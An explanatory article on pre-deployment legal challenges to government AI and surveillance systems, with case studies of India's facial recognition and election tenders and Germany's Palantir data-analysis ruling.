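# Legal Challenges to Government AI Systems Before They Are Deployed

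## How a government AI system can be challenged before it is used

Governments use software to recognise faces, pick out benefit claims for investigation, sort visa applications and grade students. A legal challenge to such a system is a formal letter or court case in which a person or campaign group argues that the system is unlawful and asks the public body to change or abandon it. Most people take legal action after a system has harmed them, but a pre-deployment challenge is made earlier, when the public body has only invited bids for the system, signed a contract for it or begun testing it.

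An early challenge can stop a government AI system before anyone has lost a benefit or been jailed because of it, and before the public body has come to rely on it. But early challenges are also harder to win, because the judge has little evidence of how the system performs. In some countries, the lack of an injury to the claimant is also an obstacle.

People who bring these cases usually want more than a result for themselves, an approach lawyers call strategic litigation. In *Making Accountability Real*, Jansen Reventlow (2020) wrote that such claimants seek to change a law, policy or practice in a way that affects people beyond the case, and that they campaign and lobby alongside it. She then directed the Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for digital rights cases in Europe. Her list of goals included greater transparency and public awareness of a problem, so a group can lose in court and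 still consider the case worth funding. The Digital Freedom Fund (2020), in its litigation strategy for welfare systems, counts "practices surrounding and leading up to the use" of a system as part of the system. On that view, a group can reasonably challenge the purchase of a system before the software runs.

### From tender to regular use

Police facial recognition provides examples of each step, although no single police force clearly illustrates all of them. The software measures the faces in a picture and compares them with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police want to find. Live facial recognition does this in real time, using cameras to scan passers-by.

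A public body that wants to buy a system normally starts with a tender, a public document that describes what the software must do and invites companies to bid. India's National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB), which compiles national police data, issued one on 28 June 2019 for a nationwide face-matching system, so anyone could read what the Bureau wanted before the system existed. The estimated budget was 308 crore rupees (about 3 billion rupees), according to *NCRB's National Automated Facial Recognition System*, a page by the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a Delhi digital liberties group. The Wire's *Govt Extends Bidding Deadline for Facial Recognition Project a Third Time* (2019) put the capacity at 10 million face images, with room to grow to 50 million. When the Bureau revised the tender in June 2020, the foundation compared the two versions. *IFF's Legal Notice to the NCRB on the Revised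 RFP* reports that the Bureau now promised not to connect the system to CCTV cameras, and that it had replaced a list of named databases with the phrase "dynamic police databases".

At the tender stage, a challenger can contest the decision to buy the system and the lack of a legal basis for it. But a tender lists the features the police want, so a judge has to guess which of them the police will actually get.

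The next opportunity for a challenge comes with the contract, when the public may learn the supplier's name, the price and the length of the deal. Legal arguments at this stage are mostly about whether the public body bought the system fairly, which suits companies better than campaigners. In 2026 the data firm Palantir settled a claim that the London mayor's policing office had unlawfully blocked the Metropolitan Police from awarding it a £50 million contract, according to Law360's *Palantir Ends London Mayor Row Over Blocked £50M Deal*. The Good Law Project, an English campaign group, challenged the government's pandemic contracts for antibody tests, but in 2022 the High Court held that it had no standing, which is the right to bring a particular case (Local Government Lawyer, 2022). The judge had dismissed the claim on other grounds, so standing did not affect the outcome, but he still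 dealt with it in full, according to Mondaq's *High Court considers standing of a noneconomic operator to challenge procurement decisions*.

A system is adopted but unused when a government body has committed to it but has not switched it on. The system is about to launch once the body has set a start date.

The body also needs a legal basis, meaning a power to do what the system does. Sometimes the legislature passes a law for this purpose. That law is public from the day it passes, and in some countries people can challenge it before any official relies on it. Often the body relies on an old general power instead, which involves no public step. When South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in 2017, it relied on the power to gather information that police in England and Wales have under the common law, which is made by judges. The force published operating procedures for the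 cameras only in November 2018. The High Court noted in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* that this was after both of the deployments Edward Bridges complained of.

In November 2026, more than nine years after those first deployments, the British government announced a specific law on police facial recognition in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Scotland's ministers, by contrast, intend to make sure that police use is lawful before it starts, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

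A trial is the first stage at which the system is used on real people. A claimant can then say that the system scanned them, which nobody can say at the tender stage. A trial also produces a different kind of record, showing where the cameras stood, how long the watchlist was and how many alerts were wrong. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal recorded that South Wales Police used the cameras in its trial on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019. The force may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all of them belonging to people of no interest to the police.

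Trials also produce figures that police use to argue for wider use. London's Metropolitan Police ran a six-month pilot of fixed facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people walked past and police made 173 arrests. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that the force planned to put the cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wanted the force to wait until Parliament had legislated, and pointed to a man whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match. Regular use produces much more evidence of this kind, but only after the people concerned have been harmed.

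Several famous "pre-deployment" cases are really about pilots or limited use, so it is more accurate to describe each case by the stage the system had reached when it was challenged. In the South Wales case, judges and lawyers acknowledged that the parties had co-operated to get early guidance from the court while the system was being piloted and before a national rollout. Officials in the Netherlands had already run the welfare-fraud system SyRI in a handful of neighbourhood projects when a court ruled against it in 2020. In Baltimore, campaigners sued when the surveillance planes were about to launch, but the flights were over by the time an appeals court ruled in the campaigners' favour.

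### The letter before the lawsuit

Nearly every challenge starts with a letter. In England and Wales, this is called a letter before claim and is sent before a judicial review. In a judicial review, a judge checks whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its policy was wise.

The Ministry of Justice's *Pre-Action Protocol for Judicial Review* describes the letter a claimant should send to the public body before starting a claim. The letter identifies the decision and its date, summarises the facts, explains why the decision is unlawful, and states what the public body should do about it. The claimant can also request information and documents, as long as the request is proportionate and limited to what the claimant needs to understand the decision or frame the claim. The public body should normally answer within 14 days. It has to state clearly whether it concedes all, part or none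 of the claim, and it should enclose the requested documents or explain why it will not. If it ignores the letter, the court may impose sanctions, which may include paying costs.

For the cost of a lawyer's letter, a campaign group gets a written defence of the system within about two weeks. Neither the letter nor the claim itself stops the public body from going ahead, although the body may agree to wait until it has replied. The time limit for filing a claim also keeps running during this period. The claimant must file promptly and at the latest three months after the grounds for the claim first arose. In certain procurement cases the limit is 30 days, so a 14-day wait for a reply uses almost half the time available. A judge can extend the limit, but the two sides cannot do so by agreement.

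India's legal notice looks similar but has different roots, including a statute. Section 80 of the Code of Civil Procedure (reproduced on Indian Kanoon, a free legal database) bars anyone from suing the government or a public officer over an official act until two months after delivering a written notice. The notice must give the sender's name, description and address, the cause of action and the relief sought. A court can allow an urgent suit without notice, but it must hear the government before granting any relief. The section does not oblige the government to reply. In 2025, India's Supreme Court complained that such notices had often become empty formalities and told public authorities to take them seriously (Verdictum, 2025).

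Section 80 governs ordinary civil suits, but challenges to surveillance systems in India are usually brought as writ petitions, which ask the Supreme Court or a state's High Court to enforce constitutional rights. Writ law provides a second basis for sending a notice. In *Saraswati Industrial Syndicate v Union of India* (1974), a dispute about sugar prices, the Supreme Court adopted an old English rule about mandamus, an order that compels an official to perform a duty. The rule generally requires a petitioner to have first made "a distinct demand" and been refused, though there are exceptions. A group that doesn't plan to file an ordinary suit therefore still has good reason to send a notice, because it puts the demand on record.

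A legal notice can also lead an agency to state the legal basis for a system before it is used. The Internet Freedom Foundation sent one to India's National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB) in July 2019, followed up in the autumn, and received a detailed written reply in November, before any company had won the contract. The Bureau cited a 2009 Cabinet note about the police database that would host the new facial recognition system. *NCRB finally responds to legal notice on facial recognition* (D'Cunha, 2019) reports the foundation's response that a Cabinet note is a record of proceedings and has no statutory force.

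### Who may go to court, and when

Even someone with a good legal argument can challenge a government AI system only if a court will hear them. The rules on who can sue differ so much between countries that the same system, at the same stage, could face a lawsuit in India but not in the United States.

| Country | Who may sue | When |
|---|---|---|
| India | Any member of the public who acts in good faith, through public interest litigation in the Supreme Court or a High Court. The system need not have affected that person. | No fixed deadline, but judges may turn away a petitioner who delayed without good reason. |
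| England | Anyone with a "sufficient interest" in the decision. A human rights claim needs someone who is, or would be, a victim. | Promptly, and within three months at most; 30 days for certain procurement claims. |
| Netherlands | Under article 3:305a of the Civil Code, a foundation or association whose own articles commit it to protecting the interests at stake. | Before or after first use. The organisation must first try to settle the matter by talks. |
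| Germany | Anyone whose basic rights a statute affects personally, presently and directly, by complaint to the Federal Constitutional Court. | Within one year of the statute's entry into force, even if no official has yet used it. |
| United States | In federal court, a person with a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. | Once the injury has happened or is imminent. |

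The English row leaves out the difficulty of proving that a system affected the claimant, which is acute with live facial recognition. The South Wales software deleted the face of anyone not on the watchlist almost at once. This was meant to protect people like Bridges, but it also meant that neither he nor the police could check whether the cameras had captured him. The police accepted his account "for pragmatic reasons", in the words of the Court of Appeal, and did not dispute that he was a victim, though another force could have disputed it.

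### What judges test

Most of the European and Indian cases concern privacy. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and a state may interfere with it only when the interference is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society. India's Supreme Court set comparable conditions in its 2017 *Puttaswamy* judgment, which recognised privacy as a constitutional right.

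For a measure to be "in accordance with the law", it must have a legal basis, and the rules must be public, let people foresee how officials will apply them, and guard against arbitrary use. European lawyers call these standards for the rules "quality of law". In *Malone v United Kingdom*, a case about phone tapping, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because no law showed with reasonable clarity how far the authorities' discretion went. Britain then passed a law that required a warrant, as Jansen Reventlow recounts. For a watchlist, the equivalent question is whether the rules make clear who may be put on it. Judges can accept a police force's own policies as "law" for this purpose, provided the force has published them and they actually limit what an officer may decide.

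Necessity depends on whether there are alternatives. If officers could find a man wanted on a warrant by knocking at his front door, it is hard to call scanning a shopping street for him necessary. The Internet Freedom Foundation made a different argument in its 2020 notice, that the Indian system could not be necessary because no facial recognition is completely accurate. But the test does not require perfect accuracy, and the argument has become weaker as the technology has improved. The Home Office now says a new algorithm for searching stored images, which it has had independently tested, is highly accurate and free of bias.

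The last test is proportionality, meaning whether the gain justifies the intrusion, given how many people it affects and how deeply. To fight money laundering, the Indian government required people to link their bank accounts to Aadhaar, the national biometric identity number. India's Supreme Court struck down the requirement, objecting to a rule that "targets every resident of the country as a suspicious person". English judges combine necessity and proportionality in four questions: whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether something less intrusive would have been enough, and whether the balance is fair.

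The quality-of-law test suits an early challenge better than the proportionality test. A judge can decide quality of law by reading the papers, so it hardly matters that the system has barely run. Proportionality depends on facts about benefits and harms, and before regular use the benefits are only predicted, while the harm to any one person may look slight. According to the Court of Appeal's press summary, the judges in the South Wales case called the potential benefits great and the impact on Bridges minor, and he lost on that point.

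Some duties apply before a system starts, and courts can also check these from documents. In the UK, a public body must write a data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing of personal data, and the public sector equality duty requires it to consider how its plans affect groups such as women and ethnic minorities. Bridges won on both grounds. On the equality duty, it was enough that the police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased. He did not have to show that it was, and there was no clear evidence of bias.

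### What a court can order

The mildest remedy is a declaration, a formal statement that the body acted unlawfully. Bridges got one. A declaration does not itself stop the body from using the system, and the body is free to rewrite its policies and carry on. A quashing order cancels a decision, such as one to adopt a policy or award a contract, although the body can usually make the decision again if it follows the rules. An injunction forbids the use of the system, and an interim injunction does so while the case is still going on. An early challenger most needs an interim injunction, because a case can easily outlast a six-month trial of a system. The British plan of November 2026 would let a new watchdog seek an injunction against a police force that breaks the rules, though only in extreme cases.

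Many challenges end without a court order because the public body backs down, which it can do at any stage. Teachers in Houston sued over a statistical model that was already fully deployed, and which their school district had used in 221 dismissals in a single year. The two sides settled before a full trial, and the district reportedly agreed to stop using the model for personnel decisions. A withdrawal is quick and cheap, and it spares the claimant the risk of losing. But it leaves no ruling for later claimants to rely on, and it does not bind the body for long unless the settlement says so. India's crime records bureau, for example, cancelled its facial recognition tender on 22 June 2020 and issued the revised one the same day.

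## India: legal notices against surveillance tenders

Between 2018 and 2024, opponents challenged three Indian surveillance projects at the tender stage: a hub for monitoring social media, a national facial recognition system, and a plan to watch polling stations with drones and cameras. The government dropped the social media hub and the polling station plan. It kept the facial recognition project despite two legal notices, although the police agency behind it rewrote the tender between the two notices. Of the three, the facial recognition project is the most useful for judging what a notice can achieve.

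### The Social Media Communication Hub

In April 2018 the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting invited bids for a Social Media Communication Hub. The Social Science Research Council's *After Backlash, India's Government Retracts a Plan* describes a planned "New Media Command Room" with 20 social media staff, who would trawl sites such as Facebook and Instagram, collect people's data and messages and build profiles from them. *Social Media Communications Hub (SMCH)*, a page by SFLC.in, a Delhi group of technology lawyers, says the ministry also wanted to analyse large volumes of data from many platforms in real time. The ministry may have already tried in January. Sikh Siyasat (2018), a Sikh news site, reported that it advertised the hub that month and gave up when too few companies bid, though other accounts begin in April.

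Mahua Moitra, then a state legislator from West Bengal for the opposition Trinamool Congress, petitioned the Supreme Court to stop the project. The hub had not yet affected anyone, but Indian law allows public interest petitions in such cases. She argued that the software would comprehensively monitor platforms including WhatsApp, Twitter and Instagram and track the content of emails. The WhatsApp claim was doubtful, since the service encrypts messages between sender and recipient and a contractor could not simply have collected them. Because the software did not exist, both sides could argue only about what the ministry had requested.

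On 18 June the court refused Moitra an urgent hearing, according to Madhyamam's *Centre withdraws social media hub policy*. On 13 July three judges asked the government to respond and asked the Attorney General, K. K. Venugopal, to assist them. Reports differ on the wording of the case's best-known remark, which was made at that hearing. LiveLaw's *Plan to set up social media hub for monitoring social media dropped* reports the court as saying that the government seems to want to tap WhatsApp messages and that this "will be like creating a surveillance state". exchange4media's *Social Media Communications Hub proposal withdrawn* reports the court as saying that if the government starts tapping messages, India will be moving towards a surveillance state. It attributes the remark to Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, who a year earlier had written the leading opinion in *Puttaswamy*, the privacy judgment.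 In this conditional version, he was asking what the government intended and had not yet condemned the tender. The remark was oral and not legally binding in either version.

On 3 August, 17 days before the ministry was due to open the bids, Venugopal told the court that the government was withdrawing the proposal, according to The Week's *Modi govt scraps plan to set up social media 'surveillance' hub* (2018). The court then closed the case. The minister responsible, Rajyavardhan Rathore, had defended the hub in Parliament and denied any plan to control social media.

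The ministry probably saw withdrawing the tender as the easier option, since it had signed no contract and would otherwise have had to defend the tender before judges who were already suspicious of it. Moitra got everything she wanted, but the court never decided whether a ministry needs a statute before it buys such a system. Less than eleven months later, another part of the government issued a tender that raised the same question.

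### What the Bureau asked for in 2019

The National Crime Records Bureau's 172-page *Request For Proposal To procure National Automated Facial Recognition System (AFRS)* set out a plan for a central database of faces, located in Delhi, that every police station in the country could search. The database would receive photographs every 30 minutes from the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS), where Indian police stations record crimes and suspects. An officer could submit a photograph, sketch or video frame and receive likely matches, on a phone if necessary.

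The functions described so far would have sped up a detective's search through mugshots. But the Bureau also wanted the software to take faces from CCTV feeds, with no limit on the number of cameras, and raise an alert whenever one matched a "blacklist". It wanted to add photographs from newspapers, police raids and members of the public to what it called the criminal's repository, with tags for sex, age, scars and tattoos. It also wanted to compare suspects with passport photographs, prison records, a government website for missing children and "any other image database available with police/other entity". A person could therefore end up in a criminal search by applying for a passport or standing in the background of a news photograph.

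The Bureau acknowledged in its tender that computer-based face recognition has "reasonable accuracy under controlled conditions only", and it recommended also using fingerprints or iris scans to weed out duplicate records. Yet it also required the software to cope with bad lighting, low-quality images, beards, make-up and plastic surgery, and to match one CCTV image with another.

Campaigners and reporters often give the budget for the face system as 308 crore rupees, but in the tender the Bureau used that figure for the whole second phase of CCTNS, which included handheld terminals for police stations. The face system alone would presumably have cost less.

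### The first notice and the Bureau's reply

The Internet Freedom Foundation sent its first notice on 18 July 2019, about three weeks after the tender came out. The foundation's own post from that November gives the date as 18 August, but its second notice cites the first by its reference number and the July date, and The Wire also reported that the notice went out in July. D'Cunha reports in *We might be in the market* that the foundation sent copies to the home minister, Amit Shah, and the home secretary. The foundation asked the Bureau to recall the tender until adequate safeguards existed and warned that it might otherwise go to court.

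The foundation built its case on *Puttaswamy*. In the leading opinion, Chandrachud held that the state may intrude on privacy only if a law permits it, the aim is legitimate and the means are proportionate to the aim. Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul, in a separate opinion, added a requirement of procedural safeguards against abuse. The foundation listed three requirements in its 2019 notice and all four in 2020. Marda (2020), in *View*, cited a 2019 ruling in which the Bombay High Court held that the state must show its action is proportionate and cannot simply claim law and order or security. Marda is a legal researcher who later helped the foundation with its second notice, so her view of the dispute is not independent.

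The foundation's strongest ground was that no statute authorised the project. The Bureau answered on 5 November that the Cabinet had approved it, citing the 2009 Cabinet note about CCTNS. The foundation replied, convincingly, that a Cabinet note is not a law. A statute is required so that the executive cannot authorise its own intrusions, and the Cabinet is part of the executive. The note also predates *Puttaswamy* by eight years, so its drafters could not have written it to meet the test set in that judgment.

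The Bureau's better argument was that the system involved no new intrusion to authorise. It wrote that the system only "automates the existing Police procedure of matching suspects' photos" with images that agencies already hold. An official quoted by The Hindu also said that police already do this by hand, and that the software would search only people who appear in CCTNS, such as accused persons, prisoners and missing people. A judge might well have accepted that ordinary police powers were sufficient for a system limited in this way. But the tender described a broader system that could check every face passing a camera and search the photos of passport holders, which a detective with an album cannot do.

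Ministers repeated the narrower account in Parliament. On 4 March 2020, G. Kishan Reddy, a junior home minister, said in a written answer, recorded in the Rajya Sabha's *Automated facial recognition system* (2020), that the system "will use police records" and would not violate privacy. At the time, the tender that listed the passport database was still open for bids.

The foundation also warned of misidentification and of discrimination by religion, geography, class or caste, citing research at MIT and Georgetown University and the London police's own trials. The Bureau denied any such threat, saying the system would comply with standards from NIST, the US standards institute. But the standard it named, ANSI/NIST-ITL 1-2011, is a format for exchanging biometric files, so software can comply with it and still misidentify people. The tender did include a relevant requirement, a benchmark in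 NIST's tests of face recognition software, but the part of the reply that The Wire printed doesn't mention it. The Bureau addressed the risk more directly when it said that it would buy the system only after a satisfactory test run, and that investigators would have to check a match against other facts.

According to D'Cunha's summary of the reply, the Bureau saw no need for proportionality or safeguards and pointed to device security and protection against unauthorised access. The foundation's summary is slightly harsh, since the Bureau also promised a standard operating procedure with safeguards against discrimination. But the Bureau described these safeguards only as future plans, and a police agency can rewrite its own procedure whenever it likes.

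Both sides made some weak arguments. The foundation complained that the system would collect images without people's knowledge or consent. The Bureau answered that the main purpose was to identify recovered children, unidentified people and dead bodies, which hardly explains a blacklist alert. The foundation replied that bodies begin to decompose within 24 hours, which is true but is no reason not to photograph one that police find in time. The Bureau also promised not to connect the system to Aadhaar. The foundation responded more carefully to this, pointing out that some state police forces already had access to Aadhaar data, so the data could enter the system once the databases were linked.

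Most importantly, the Bureau replied that it would use CCTV footage from public places only if it came from a crime scene, but the tender provided for the opposite. Reporters asked whether the ministry would amend the tender to match but got no answer.

Soon after sending the reply, Bureau officials emailed the foundation to say they wished to recall it. The foundation asked whether a corrected version was coming and received no clarification. It sent a rejoinder on 6 November anyway, answering the Bureau in the same paragraph-by-paragraph format and repeating its demand for withdrawal.

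### What changed in the second tender

The Bureau included the limit on cameras in the revised tender it issued on 22 June 2020. The comparison below draws on the 2019 tender, the foundation's second notice and Security Today's *NCRB revises tender for facial-recognition system*.

| Subject | 2019 tender | June 2020 tender |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Faces from CCTV feeds, with an alert for a blacklist match | No new cameras and no connection to any existing camera |
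| Crime-scene images and video | Not a separate data source | A new data source |
| Photographs from newspapers and raids | Part of the criminal repository | Dropped |
| Databases | Passports, police records, prisons, missing children and any other available | "Dynamic police databases" |
| Type of search | One face against one, or one against many | Also many against many |
| Technical standards | A list of international standards, including a NIST benchmark from 2018 or later | No list, but bidders must have entered NIST's tests in 2016 or later |
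| Speed tests | 50 test cases for matching a video to still images | 10 test cases |
| Bidder's annual turnover | At least 100 crore rupees | At least 50 crore rupees, with recognised start-ups exempt |

The first row matters most to the public. Without a camera feed, the system cannot monitor a street. An officer needs a picture before searching, which makes the system a tool for investigating particular crimes.

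In its second notice, sent on 15 July 2020, the foundation argued that allowing crime-scene video let CCTV footage back into the system. This is partly right, because footage can still enter the system if it shows the scene of a crime, and the scene can be large. After clashes at a protest march in Delhi in 2026, police said they were using camera footage to identify people allegedly involved in violence, according to The News Minute's *Explained*. Even so, searching recorded footage after an offence exposes far fewer people than permanently scanning everyone who walks past.

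The foundation had a stronger argument about the databases. The word "police" in the new phrase seems to exclude passports, which would be a real concession. But "dynamic" suggests that the list of databases can grow, and the Bureau did not say who would decide what to add. Gaps like this usually allow function creep, the use of a system for purposes beyond the original ones.

Two of the foundation's other complaints were overstated. It called a link with police "crime analytics" software a new requirement, but the 2019 tender already asked for integration with "Crime Analytics solutions". It also objected to many-against-many searches, which compare one set of faces with another, because the Bureau had not explained their purpose. But in 2019 the Bureau already wanted officers to upload photographs in bulk and receive an alert for any match, which is nearly the same.

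The rest of the second notice repeated the *Puttaswamy* requirements and added an argument about crime scenes. The foundation wrote that if the system stores the face of everyone who was present, it treats bystanders as suspects, much as the rule linking bank accounts to Aadhaar had treated every resident. This is a better objection than the one about imperfect accuracy because it does not depend on errors. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *Watch the Watchmen Series Part 4*, which followed a few weeks or months later, also argues that a fully accurate system would make people easier to follow, and so more afraid to protest.

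The Bureau's revision narrowed what the system would do but did not address the first requirement, because the system still had no basis in statute.

### How much credit the notice deserves

Bids were first due on 16 August 2019. The Bureau had extended the deadline ten times by August 2020, and then extended it again to 8 October. It cited "administrative reasons" each time, which Biometric Update's *India's NCRB extends facial recognition tender deadline for sixth time* reports for the early delays. The third extension came on 7 November 2019, the day after the foundation's rejoinder, but D'Cunha wrote that the foundation did not want to take any credit for it.

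That was sensible, because agencies rarely read a legal letter, take advice and change a procurement timetable within a day, and the Bureau had already extended the deadline twice. Disputes over who could bid are another possible explanation for the delays. Biometric Update's *Agency criticized for blocking Indian firms* reports that as early as July 2019, people who had attended the Bureau's meeting for bidders were complaining that its rules on standards, experience and certification would exclude most Indian companies. The revised tender addressed these complaints with a lower turnover threshold and an exemption for start-ups, but bidders kept asking about eligibility. At a meeting on the revised tender, whose participants included NEC, Thales and Idemia, the Bureau confirmed that consortiums could not bid, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric facial recognition contracts from Indian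 government for police and railways*. The tenth extension came weeks after the Bureau had clarified the eligibility rules, according to Biometric Update's *Bids for India's national biometric facial recognition system pushed back*. The pandemic can't have helped either, as India went into lockdown two days after the Bureau announced on 23 March 2020 that it was revising the tender.

Bidders' complaints do not explain the change on cameras, however. The companies objected to the rules on who could bid, and a supplier has no obvious reason to want live matching removed from a contract. The new clause also closely matches what the Bureau told the foundation in November 2019, including the exception for crime scenes. It is reasonable to think that the notice led officials to put a limit in writing, and that they then included the same limit in the tender.

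This does not prove that the notice caused the change. The press had also been reporting on the CCTV clauses, and officials may never have intended live scanning on a national scale, in which case they were only correcting careless drafting. In *We wrote to NCRB and MHA* (April 2020), the Internet Freedom Foundation thanked the Bureau for replying to its notice and deciding to revise the tender, but called these steps insufficient. It asked for a three-year moratorium on government use of facial recognition, a data protection law and a specific law on the technology. The evidence suggests that the notice deserves some credit for the change to the camera clause and little for the delays.

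The Bureau also took the 2019 tender offline while revising it, according to Biometric Update's *National biometric facial recognition system tender delayed for eighth time*. Anyone who wanted to compare the two versions needed a copy of the old one, so it helps campaigners to save tenders on the day they appear.

### The national system in 2026

In September 2021 the Bureau issued a new tender for a system that could hold 10 million photographs and recognise people in masks. The terms reportedly favoured Indian companies. According to Biometric Update's *India's new law enforcement face biometrics RFP*, the government still promised not to connect the system directly to cameras. But the same article cites a report in the Indian publication Entrackr that the system would analyse faces from CCTV, social media accounts, passport photographs and newspapers. If that is right, the Bureau had reversed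 part of its 2020 concession.

There has been no clear sign of a contract or launch since then, and the national system does not appear to be running. The Bureau has not had the same trouble with its other databases. All 17,762 of India's police stations were using CCTNS by June 2026, according to ANI's *17,762 Police Stations Use CCTNS* (2026). The national fingerprint system has grown from 3.2 million records in 2012 to 11.2 million, Pankaj (2026) reported in *Defective Fingerprint See Sharp Drop*. The police network that the face system was meant to draw on is already in place, so a new tender could move faster than the first.

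Facial recognition spread despite the legal notices. *Facial Recognition In India* (Maurya, 2026) describes cameras at railway stations, airports and religious sites that scan crowds and match faces with police and government databases in real time. The police in Hyderabad and Delhi also have their own systems. The Bureau removed live scanning from its national tender in 2020, but many smaller projects use it, and campaigners have to find and challenge each one separately.

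The law has changed less than the technology. In 2022 Parliament passed the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, which lets the Bureau store photographs and other biometric records of people whom police arrest or courts convict. This act gives the government a stronger legal basis for part of the database than a Cabinet note does, although it does not deal with facial recognition. In 2023 Parliament passed a data protection act, which the foundation had wanted in principle, but it has broad exemptions for government agencies. India still has no specific law on facial recognition, and the Delhi police rely on an internal order of June 2022.

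### The election tender of 2024

The Internet Freedom Foundation got a much quicker result with the next big tender it opposed. In December 2023 the National Informatics Centre, the government's IT agency, invited bids through its procurement company, NICSI, for equipment to monitor state and national elections. The tender covered drones, surveillance vehicles, a central control room and live webcasts from at least 5 to 10 percent of polling stations. It also covered facial recognition cameras "for verification of the voters" and software to count people in the queue, monitor the voting machines and flag malpractice, according to Biometric Update's *India govt blocks plans to procure facial recognition, drones to monitor election*.

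In January 2024, about three months before the general election, the foundation wrote to the agency and to the Election Commission, the independent body that runs Indian elections. Its main argument was that people expect privacy when they vote, and that a camera in the polling station could intimidate them. It added that recognition errors, which vary with gender, age and complexion, could turn away legitimate voters. This harm was more concrete than any in the dispute with the Bureau, where the worst cases depended on how police would use a match. A voter wrongly rejected at a polling station could lose the chance to vote, with little time to correct the error. The foundation asked for a full privacy impact assessment.

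Within days, a spokesperson for the Election Commission of India (ECI) announced on X that the Commission had told NICSI to cancel the tender immediately. The spokesperson wrote that the tender "was not floated with ECI approval" and that the Commission would not allow any invasion of citizens' privacy during elections. The full text is in National Herald's *Lok Sabha 2024*.

Given its timing, the letter probably influenced the decision, but the Commission did not mention it. The Commission said only that it acted when the tender "came to notice", and news outlets were also covering the tender that week. The decision was also easy, because the Commission was about to run a national vote that depended on public trust and could blame somebody else for the idea.

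The Commission may have been less surprised than it sounded. NICSI wrote in the tender that the Commission wanted webcasts from as many polling stations as possible, though webcasting is very different from matching voters' faces. The Commission had also planned to verify voters by facial recognition in the Karnataka state election the year before. National Herald, a newspaper with ties to the opposition Congress party, thought it unlikely that NICSI had acted without approval from two ministries, but offered no document to support this.

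Prateek Waghre, the foundation's executive director, welcomed the cancellation and called for an investigation into how the tender had come about, but he could not force one. Because the tender was cancelled before the matter reached a judge, no official had to explain under oath who had written the specification or why it included checking voters' faces.

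## Germany and France: systems stopped before first use

Courts in Germany and France have ruled on whether systems that had never run were lawful. None of the Indian disputes over tenders ended in such a ruling. The German case is especially useful because the Federal Constitutional Court decided complaints against two almost identical police laws together on 16 February 2023. Nobody had used the Hamburg law, but police in Hesse, the state around Frankfurt, were using theirs thousands of times a year.

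### The software and the two laws

Hesse bought Gotham, a program from the American data firm Palantir, in 2017 and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The state government argued that keeping police records in separate databases with separate access rules could hide signs of a coming crime. It cited the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group whose murders police across Germany had failed to connect for years.

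The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the official English version of the judgment, describes the system. The software regularly copied data from three police systems. The largest concern was the case management system, which holds almost every matter officers handle, including accident reports and the names of witnesses and people who file complaints. Officers could also add telephone records, the contents of seized phones and internal police messages. They could search all of this at once for links between people, groups, places and objects. DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023) gave the example of criminals who blow up cash machines. At a hearing in December 2022, the Hesse interior ministry said that 2,099 people had access to the platform and used it in about 14,000 cases a year.

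Hesse passed a law for the software in 2018, a year after buying it. The new section 25a of its police act allowed an analysis "in justified individual cases" for two purposes. The first was to avert a danger, for example to someone's life, and accounted for about 2,000 cases a year. The second was to prevent serious crime before any particular danger had appeared, and accounted for the other 12,000.

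Hamburg adopted nearly the same wording in December 2019 but never built a platform. Bavaria had signed a framework contract with Palantir that let other states order the software without holding their own tender. Hamburg had not decided whether to order it, according to the full German text of the Bundesverfassungsgericht's ruling, *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* (2023).

### How people whom nobody had flagged could sue

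Five people filed the Hesse complaint on 2 July 2019, two days before the time limit of one year after the law took effect. The lead complainant was Silvia Gingold, according to a letter to the court in which their lawyer, the law professor Tobias Singelnstein, dropped some side issues from the case (Singelnstein 2022). Six people filed the Hamburg complaint in November 2020. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), which brings civil rights cases, organised it with a journalists' union, the Humanist Union, a law students' group and a lawyers' association, according to its *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*.

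None of the eleven complainants had to show that an officer had ever searched for them, which would have been impossible in Hamburg because police there had not yet used the system. Hesse's government objected that the complainants should have gone to the lower courts first, and Hamburg's also doubted that the complaint was admissible. The Constitutional Court found the main argument admissible in both cases because it seemed possible that the laws violated the complainants' rights.

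The judges reached that conclusion because they thought an analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose personal data it uses, whether or not it flags them. Since the Hesse platform drew on records of accidents and witnesses, this could be almost anyone. At the hearing, the Hesse ministry inadvertently helped the complainants by saying that nobody in the data was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because a person became involved as soon as an officer recorded anything about them. People also rarely learn that police have analysed their data, so requiring them to wait for proof would have protected the law from almost any challenge.

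Much of the complaint still failed at this stage. The complainants had also attacked the rules on notifying people, on oversight and on the use of data from bugged homes, and the Hamburg group had raised the special problems of complex algorithms. The judges refused to examine any of this because the complainants had not explained why other data protection and police laws did not already contain the safeguards they wanted. Someone who challenges a system before it is used has no case file to work from, so the argument has to come from a close reading of the statutes, and the complainants had not read them closely enough. The judges considered only whether the laws set a high enough bar for running an analysis to prevent crime.

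### Why more data and stronger methods need a better reason

The right at stake is informational self-determination, broadly a person's control over what others do with their data. German law already had rules on police reuse of old records. The same authority may generally reuse data for the same task. A new purpose must be important enough that the police could have collected the data afresh by similarly intrusive means.

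The judges held that these rules were no longer sufficient on their own. The rules date from a time when officers read files themselves, which limited how much the police could find out. Software removes that limit. By linking records, it can reveal facts that no single record contains, such as where a person usually goes and whom they meet. It can also cast suspicion on people who have given no cause for it. The judges therefore required the analysis to have its own justification, in addition to the one for collecting the data.

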